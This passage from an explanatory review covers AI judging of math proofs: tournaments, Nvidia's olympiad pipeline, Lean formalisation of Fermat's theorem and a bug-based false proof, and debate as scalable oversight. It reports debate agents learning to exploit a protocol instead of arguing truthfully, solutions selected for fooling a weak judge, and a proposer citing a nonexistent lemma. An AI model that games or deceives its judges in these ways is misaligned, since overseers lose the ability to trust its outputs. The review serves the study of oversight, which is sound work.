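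On two harder olympiad problems, GPT-5 judged 48 proofs, all with serious errors, and accepted 7 of them. Taking a majority of five judgments or supplying a correct solution didn't fix this. Suppose 5 of 100 proofs are right and the judge accepts all five. At GPT-5's error rate, it would also accept about 14 of the 95 wrong ones, so most of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

### Comparing one aspect at a time

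The question given to the judge may matter more than whether it compares solutions or scores them. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) ran knockout tournaments between solutions. Five judges decide each match, and each looks at one aspect of the solutions, such as logical soundness. Every judge sees the pair in both orders, because models tend to favour a solution for its position. If a judge's preference changes with the order, the program picks a side at random.

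The test used contest problems with final answers, not proofs. For each problem, a model wrote eight solutions and a smaller model judged them.

| How the solution is chosen | GPT-5.2, AIME (%) | GPT-5.2, HMMT (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIME (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, HMMT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 96.7 | 50.5 |
| Knockout, one general question | 66.7 | 28.0 | 94.7 | 47.3 |
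| Knockout, the same question five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 95.3 | 49.5 |
| Five aspects, each solution judged alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 96.7 | 50.5 |
| Knockout, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 98.0 | 54.8 |

With GPT-5.2 on AIME, asking the judge the same general question five times instead of once added less than 3 points, while asking about five different aspects added 16. Judging each solution alone on five aspects also did better than comparing solutions with a general question. These results fit the idea that a judge repeats its mistakes, and that different questions make it look for different errors.

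The aspect tournament had the best score in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and chess. In mathematics, its lead over judging each solution separately on the same aspects is less certain, because only one of the four comparisons in the table, GPT-5.2 on AIME, was statistically significant. The HMMT scores are surprisingly low for such strong models, possibly because the answers had to fit a fixed format.

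The method needs 70 calls to the judge per problem (seven matches, each judged on five aspects in two orders), compared with 40 for judging each of the eight solutions separately. Guan and Du didn't test whether a majority vote could match the method if the same amount of computation were used to generate more attempts.

### Choosing from hundreds of olympiad proofs

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Nvidia entered in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The system generates, criticises and selects proofs using three versions of the model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general release, one that Nvidia trained further on examples of proofs and critiques, and one that Nvidia trained with rewards for good proofs. It writes in ordinary mathematical language and uses no proof checker.

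The system first writes 384 proofs for each problem. Each version makes 16 attempts with each of eight prompts, which suggest different strategies, such as starting with small lemmas or looking for counterexamples. The two specially trained versions then judge every proof eight times each, scoring it 1 if it is complete, 0.5 if it has minor faults and 0 if it has a fatal error. The system accepts a proof only if all 16 scores are 1.

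If no proof passes, the system takes the 16 with the highest average scores. It sends each one, along with up to eight critiques, back to all three versions, and each version writes four revisions, making 192 new proofs. The system checks these the same way and adds them to the old ones, so a bad revision never replaces a better original. The search lasts at most eight rounds.

The search ends with up to three finalists, one from each version. Each of the three versions then grades every finalist 16 times on the olympiad's scale of 0 to 7, so each finalist receives 48 grades. The system submits the proof with the highest average grade, or the shorter one if two tie.

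Requiring 16 perfect scores makes the system reject most correct proofs. Moshkov and colleagues tested this and other rules on 300 proofs from a separate set of problems, using the grades of three other companies' models as the standard.

| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted (%) | Right proofs rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| General release, all 8 judgments | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reward-trained version, all 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
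| Example-trained version, all 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both trained versions, all 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |
| Both trained versions, at least 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |

Requiring unanimity makes sense here because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a rejected correct proof usually stays near the top of the list, where the system can revise it or submit it later. Even so, one of the 25 proofs accepted under the strict rule was badly wrong. A counterexample refuted its main claim, but all three versions had given it perfect scores, and more judgments from the same models wouldn't have caught the error.

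At the IMO, the system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It accepted proofs of four problems, and the official graders gave all four full marks. For the other two problems, it submitted its highest-ranked proofs, which earned one point each. The whole run used 2.3 billion tokens.

The system's own scores had predicted about 32 points. The outside models graded the proofs after the contest and also arrived at about 32, because they too gave the two failed proofs too much credit. Moshkov and colleagues call this a shared blind spot. The error rates in the table could therefore be too low, since they rely on the same outside models.

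Mixing the versions helped more than making extra attempts with one. On 30 test problems, doubling the reward-trained version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256 raised the total score from outside graders from 135 to 139 points out of 210. Adding 64 attempts by the example-trained version instead, which used about the same number of tokens, raised the total to 159.

Letting a model learn from other attempts didn't help. In one experiment, the model revised each proof using notes from all the attempts at the problem. It produced accepted proofs for 42 of 51 problems, compared with 44 when it saw only the proof it was revising and critiques of that proof. In another experiment, the model solved 22 of 47 problems by combining four different proofs, the same number as when it revised one proof at a time. The system therefore relies on criticism and selection rather than a debate in which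 agents read one another's solutions.

To save effort, the team also tried judging each first-round proof only three times and keeping the top 32. This discarded many proofs that needed work but were on the right track. For 44 percent of the problems that the full system had solved by revision, it discarded the early proof that had led to the accepted one.

### Proofs that a program checks

A proof checker removes the need to persuade a judge. If an agent tried to prove in Lean that the coat originally cost 96 euros, Lean would reject the proof even if every other agent agreed. Agents don't have to vote on whether a step is valid, and they can build on one another's results without rechecking them.

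In September 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had already proved it in 1995, so the new achievement was writing the whole argument in a form a computer could check. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher.

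Their early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, helped build. Prove2Me keeps every statement in a shared tree, linked by proofs to the statements it depends on. An agent can search the tree for a statement that still needs a proof or for an existing result to use.

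In November, a team of 1,000 agents reproduced the formal proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) report in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that the agents used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. A lead agent divided up the work, and the other 999 claimed tasks and shared notes in a common database. Each agent checked its proofs in Lean and submitted them to a shared collection, where a grader checked them again.

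The shorter time doesn't show how much the larger team helped, because these agents also ran on a newer model and started with a list of 60 statements to prove, the definitions they needed, and 47 proved lemmas from the first project. Choosing good intermediate statements is a large part of the work in a proof like this.

The agents still have to agree on who will prove what, and on the exact statements and definitions. If two agents define the same object differently, Lean may accept both proofs, but the results can't be combined until someone proves that the definitions are equivalent. An intermediate statement can also be too weak for the next step, or false and therefore impossible to prove.

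The final statement must also express Fermat's theorem correctly. Without the word "positive", it would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If it covered only n = 4, the agents could prove it much more easily, and Lean would accept the proof even though it established far less than Fermat's theorem. Anthropic therefore used a program to confirm that the statement in its September proof matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

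People also have to check what a proof assumes. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the September proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and has no placeholders for missing steps. That month, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed why this check matters by describing a false proof, only a few lines long, that Lean had marked as correct.

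The false proof used a bug in how Lean cuts up text. For one unusual request, Lean's logical definition gave an empty text, while its compiled code returned the whole original. This implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The proof relied on an option that trusts the compiled code, not on a fault in Lean's core checker. That option adds an axiom, which appeared when Lean's command for listing a proof's axioms was run. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days.

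## Can debate help a weaker judge recognise a wrong solution?

Most mathematical arguments aren't written in Lean, so a person or a model has to judge them, and models that grade proofs without help accept some badly flawed ones. Judging is harder when the solver is much better at mathematics than the judge. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system on tasks that the supervisor can't do. This problem also affects training, because a model trained on a judge's verdicts learns to produce whatever the judge accepts.

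### How objections can make checking easier

Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, and for harder ones can still recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip. On the hardest tasks, a flaw may be too subtle for the person to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its objection may itself be mistaken, so the original system needs a chance to reply. In debate, the two systems continue this exchange until they reach a point that the judge can decide unaided.

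Their example of counting primes shows how little the judge may have to do. Suppose a proposer claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6. The proposer must split its total between the two halves of the range, and the critic picks a half with a false count. They repeat this until one number is left, and the judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | Proposer's split | Half the critic picks |
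|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 1 + 2 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 15 |

The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and notice that 15 = 3 × 5. Each split halves the range, so 20 splits are enough for about a million numbers. Irving and colleagues prove more generally that, with perfect play on both sides, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time.

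The proof assumes that the critic can always find the false half. In an ordinary mathematical argument, a dishonest proposer may be able to break its claim into steps that contain an error too hard for the critic to find. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to train agents under a protocol designed to prevent this. The agents learned to exploit weaknesses in the protocol instead of arguing truthfully. But the model had one billion parameters and the questions tested reading comprehension, so the result is weak evidence about strong models and mathematics.

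### Consultancy and the early experiments

A judge might do better after a debate simply because it has read more reasoning. To find out whether the opponent matters, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which one speaker argues for an answer and nobody replies. They also test the judge without any arguments. In many early experiments, the consultant had to defend an answer picked at random from one right and one wrong option, so a judge that always believed the consultant would be right half the time.

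Debate helped judges in early reading comprehension tests where they couldn't see the text. Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes an experiment by Anthropic in which model judges answered 76 percent of questions correctly after hearing persuasive debaters, compared with 54 percent without a debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

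In those tests, the debaters could tell the judge about passages it hadn't read. A judge of a maths debate already has the whole problem and lacks only the ability to solve it. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found that debate beat direct answering when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but had mixed results when they didn't.

Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa (2024) tested debate on grade-school mathematics in *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems*. They generated 100 wrong answers to GSM8K questions, each with a purported proof, and had four judge models choose between the right and wrong answers. Seven models took turns as debaters. Judges did only slightly better with debate than with consultancy, and not consistently better than when they heard no arguments.

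They also rated each debater's persuasiveness by how often it won, using the Elo system from chess. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Some judges seemed biased towards arguments from their own model family. The GPT-3.5 Turbo judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 Turbo debater, and the small Llama 2 judge with the larger Llama 2 debater.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. The strongest judge, GPT-4o, needed little help, since even its smaller version solves over 90 percent of GSM8K problems alone. A fair test of oversight must use problems that the judge usually can't solve.

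### A critic that chooses its side

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses harder problems and a fairer form of consultancy. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution and defends it. In the debate version, a critic running on the same model reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. The proposer and critic then exchange two rounds of messages, both writing at the same time in each round. A weaker model reads everything and judges whether the solution is right.

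No model has to defend an answer it would reject, so the consultant isn't handicapped by arguing for a randomly chosen answer. The experiment also includes two shorter formats, in which the judge sees either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening message, without rebuttals.

Most of the solutions are right, so a judge could score well by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore use macro-F1, the average of two scores:

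F1 for right solutions = 2 × right solutions accepted/(right solutions + solutions accepted)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected/(wrong solutions + solutions rejected)

If 75 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75 percent. Its F1 is 150/175 = 0.86 for right solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.43.

The preprint covers programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles where the solver must work out a hidden rule. In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added olympiad-level mathematics in a post, *When does debate help a weak judge*. The table shows macro-F1 for all eight combinations of models and task.

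| Task | Proposer and critic / judge | Solution alone | Solution and defence | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
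| Code | gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in five of the eight combinations of models and task. The exceptions were gpt-oss on code and the weakest Qwen pair on both of its tasks. On code and puzzles, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. In the three code and puzzle combinations where debate beat consultancy, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right ones stayed about the same.

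In mathematics, debate beat consultancy by 15.5 points with the larger Qwen pair, 6.4 with gpt-oss and 3.4 with the smaller Qwen pair. But consultancy was a poor baseline, because all three judges did worse after reading the proposer's defence than after reading the solution alone. According to the post, transcripts show that the defence often led judges to accept wrong solutions. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, full debate gained 4.9 points with the larger Qwen pair, made almost no difference with gpt-oss and lost 5.0 points with the smaller Qwen pair.

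In mathematics, debate protected judges from one-sided persuasion, but only one of the three judges did better with debate than with no persuasion at all. The evidence for debate is much better on code and puzzles. In the three combinations where debate worked, it beat the solution-only format by 15 to 19 points.

Rebuttals had no clear benefit. In three mathematics comparisons, the judge's score after the full debate was 1.9 points lower, 1.9 points higher and 5.0 points lower than after one critique. For the code and puzzle pairs that benefited from debate, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals on 94 to 99 percent of problems. The shortest useful protocol in these experiments is therefore a solution, one critique and a verdict.

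### How far the judge follows the critic

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic writes. On code, neither condition held for gpt-oss or the smaller Qwen pair. Both critics were about as accurate as their judges were alone. When the gpt-oss judge reached a correct verdict without a critic, it had worked through the solution itself in 67 to 82 percent of the reviewed cases. With a critic, it did so in 16 to 31 percent, and it mostly summarised what the debaters had written.

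Five pairings are too few to establish the rule, but the result of changing the judge fits it. The team replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had served as the critic. The judge's score when it saw only the code solutions rose from 0.661 to 0.801, while its score after debate barely moved, from 0.833 to 0.837. Debate's lead over consultancy shrank from 14.0 to 3.3 points because the stronger judge needed less help.

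The judge's prompt also contributed to debate's lead. It included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence and look for a counterexample. Removing them improved the smaller judge's verdicts in consultancy and cut debate's lead from 14.0 to 7.3 points. The 7.3-point lead is the better estimate of the critic's contribution.

In the three combinations where debate worked on code and puzzles, judges that read a critique scored within 3 points of the critic. A supervisor could have got about the same accuracy by skipping the judge and using the critic's verdicts. Relying on those verdicts is good enough if the critic is honest, but oversight is supposed to work even when the supervisor can't assume honesty.

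The post also separates cases where the critic was right from those where it was wrong. It reports the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions that the judge classified correctly.

| Models | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b / gpt-oss-20b | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges are mostly "rubber stamping" the critic's verdict, but the figures suggest that they copy it less often than that. With only two possible verdicts, a judge that always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. These judges seem to have followed right critics about 80 to 90 percent of the time and wrong ones about half the time. Critics also tend to be wrong on harder problems, where the judge might have made the same mistake alone. Measuring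 how many errors the critic caused therefore requires a control without it, as with agents that change their answers after reading their peers' work.

Some of the critics' checks were superficial. In a pilot debate about handing out candy to 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which did not match the official answer, but the critic declared the derivation sound and the arithmetic verified. In another debate, the proposer assumed without proof that a sequence gave the largest possible value. The critic accepted the assumption, and the final answer happened to be right. A benchmark that grades only final answers would count the second debate as a success, so the preprint left mathematics out.

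### Objections to the measure and the design

Julian Michael, a co-author of the study that trained debaters to win, raised two objections in the comments on the post. One is that a judge can raise its macro-F1 by accepting and rejecting in balanced proportions, even if it can't tell right from wrong. If half of all solutions are right, a judge that accepts solutions at random has a macro-F1 of 0.50 when it accepts half of all solutions and 0.40 when it accepts 90 percent. Consultancy makes judges accept more solutions, so it could score lower for this reason alone.

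Elasky and colleagues agreed that this could happen and calculated how much it mattered. With the larger Qwen pair on code, random judges with the same acceptance rates would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy. That accounts for about 1 of the 14 points. They also recalculated the results with Youden's J:

J = share of right solutions accepted + share of wrong solutions rejected − 1

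A judge that guesses at random has an expected J of zero, whatever its acceptance rate. Debate still significantly beat consultancy on J in the same five combinations. Its lead in plain accuracy on mathematics was smaller, at 2.5 points for the larger Qwen pair, 5.0 for gpt-oss and a statistically insignificant 1.5 for the smaller Qwen pair. The reply answers the objection about consultancy, but debate's results are still weak compared with showing the judge the solution alone.

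Michael also objects that a critic free to agree isn't an adversary, so the protocol is closer to an elaborate grader than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted this description. They plan to train models in both a zero-sum game and a mixed game. In the mixed game, the debaters earn or lose reward when they disagree, and both lose when they agree on a wrong answer.

This limits what the experiment can show about oversight. A judge could safely rely on these critics' opinions because nobody had trained them to win, but that trust could become a weakness if training rewarded a critic for changing the judge's mind. Another commenter pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family and might miss the same errors.

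### Five agents checking one answer

*When Wrong Answers Look Right* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, ICML 2026) used debate to filter competition answers for benchmarks and training data. The system decides whether to accept a candidate answer without seeing the reference. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results for 195 candidate answers to 58 problems, each with one right candidate and two or three wrong ones.

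Five copies of GPT-5.2 examine each candidate. One checks the algebra, one checks whether the theorems apply, one solves the problem independently, one looks at boundary cases and one tests numbers. They exchange objections for up to five rounds, and in each round every copy must answer an opposing claim and run a new check.

Each agent then marks the answer as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. The system accepts the answer only if at least three agents mark it as supported. Failing to find a mistake doesn't count as support. If the candidate answer to the coat problem were 96, for example, an agent that had found no error but hadn't recalculated the final price would have to mark 96 as lacking enough evidence.

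| Average of three runs | Single GPT-5.2 judge | Five-agent debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 58) | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 137) | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| Accepted answers that were right (precision) | 55.1% | 92.5% |
| Problems with every candidate classified correctly | 33.3% | 59.8% |

The gain in precision is large, but under this rule the debate rejected 21 of the 58 right answers, or 36 percent. Some had solutions that were too hard to confirm, some drew mistaken objections, and others received mixed assessments. Filtering a benchmark this way would tend to remove the difficult problems that matter most. The single judge rejected even more right answers, about 28, so the rule loses right answers only in comparison with a looser rule, under which the same five agents might have accepted more.

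As with the proof graders, precision would be lower if fewer candidates were right. Here 30 percent were right. With 5 percent right and the same error rates, precision would fall to about 60 percent.

The debate used up to 25 model calls per answer and the baseline used one, so the table can't show how much the exchange itself contributed. Sun and colleagues ran a further experiment that accounted for repeated checking, and they attribute most of the remaining reduction in false acceptances to the evidence rule and the different roles. Asking about separate aspects also helped in tournaments between solutions. The finding supports varied checks and a strict standard more than it supports argument between agents. The experiment also doesn't test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, because GPT-5.2 fills every role.

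### Selecting solutions that win over the judge

Arcadia Alignment (2026), a research group, studied what could happen when solvers learn to get high scores from a judge, but it did not train any models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some tests it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, then estimated the probability that a solution was right.

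The researchers imitate training by drawing n solutions from the pool, with replacement, and keeping the one that the judge rates highest. If the pool contains N solutions, the solution ranked r-th from the bottom is chosen with probability

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With N = 50 and n = 10, the judge's favourite has a 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, chance of being chosen, compared with 2 percent under random choice. A larger n stands for more training. The researchers can select critiques in the same way, keeping those that lower the judge's rating most. This design is adversarial in the way Michael wanted, because the critic must always attack the proposer's solution and the proposer must always defend it.

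Selection succeeds when the chosen solutions are correct. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's rating alone raised their ratings but lowered their accuracy, because it favoured solutions that looked good to this judge. But on grid puzzles, the same kind of selection raised accuracy by about 20 points, so a weak judge isn't always easy to fool.

Adding one ordinary critique countered the overfitting on the programming problems. It also helped on miniF2F-Lean, a set of mathematical statements that the solver must prove in Lean. The judge's ratings fell and the selected solutions became more accurate. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference beyond that, though the estimates are too noisy to rule out a small effect in either direction. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's ratings over several ordinary critiques helped much more than picking the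 harshest one.

One transcript shows that the harshest critique isn't always the soundest. A proposer had guessed a formula for the average length of a random walk that starts at the centre of a star and ends when it has visited every point. For a centre with two points attached, the formula gives 6 steps. After one critique also calculated 6 and found no contradiction, the judge gave the solution a 59 percent chance of being right. The harshest critique calculated 4, called this a definitive counterexample, and lowered the judge's rating to zero.

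The correct value is 5. The walk takes one step to reach a point and one to return to the centre. If E is the expected number of steps after that, then E = ½ × 1 + ½ × (2 + E), so E = 3 and the total is 2 + 3 = 5. The judge was right to reject the formula, but the calculation that persuaded the judge was also wrong.

The study is small, with 28 questions in its main experiments. Generating all the messages cost about $500 per question. The judge answered with a single word and wrote no reasoning, although letting it reason on the programming problems changed little. Sonnet debated with its reasoning mode off, so critics often announced several false errors before finding a real one. This may have made the judge distrust them. Actual training could also teach a model tricks that work on every question, which selecting among a fixed set of solutions can't reveal.

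Rebuttals raised accuracy further on programming problems and grid puzzles. On miniF2F-Lean, they increased the judge's ratings but made the selected proofs less accurate. Giving the proposer more tokens to think also worked better than debate on miniF2F-Lean, but worse on the other two tasks. Rebuttals may have done harm because the proposer had to defend even a broken proof, for example by insisting that a nonexistent lemma was in Lean's library. The judge could not look up the lemma, though Lean would have rejected the proof immediately.
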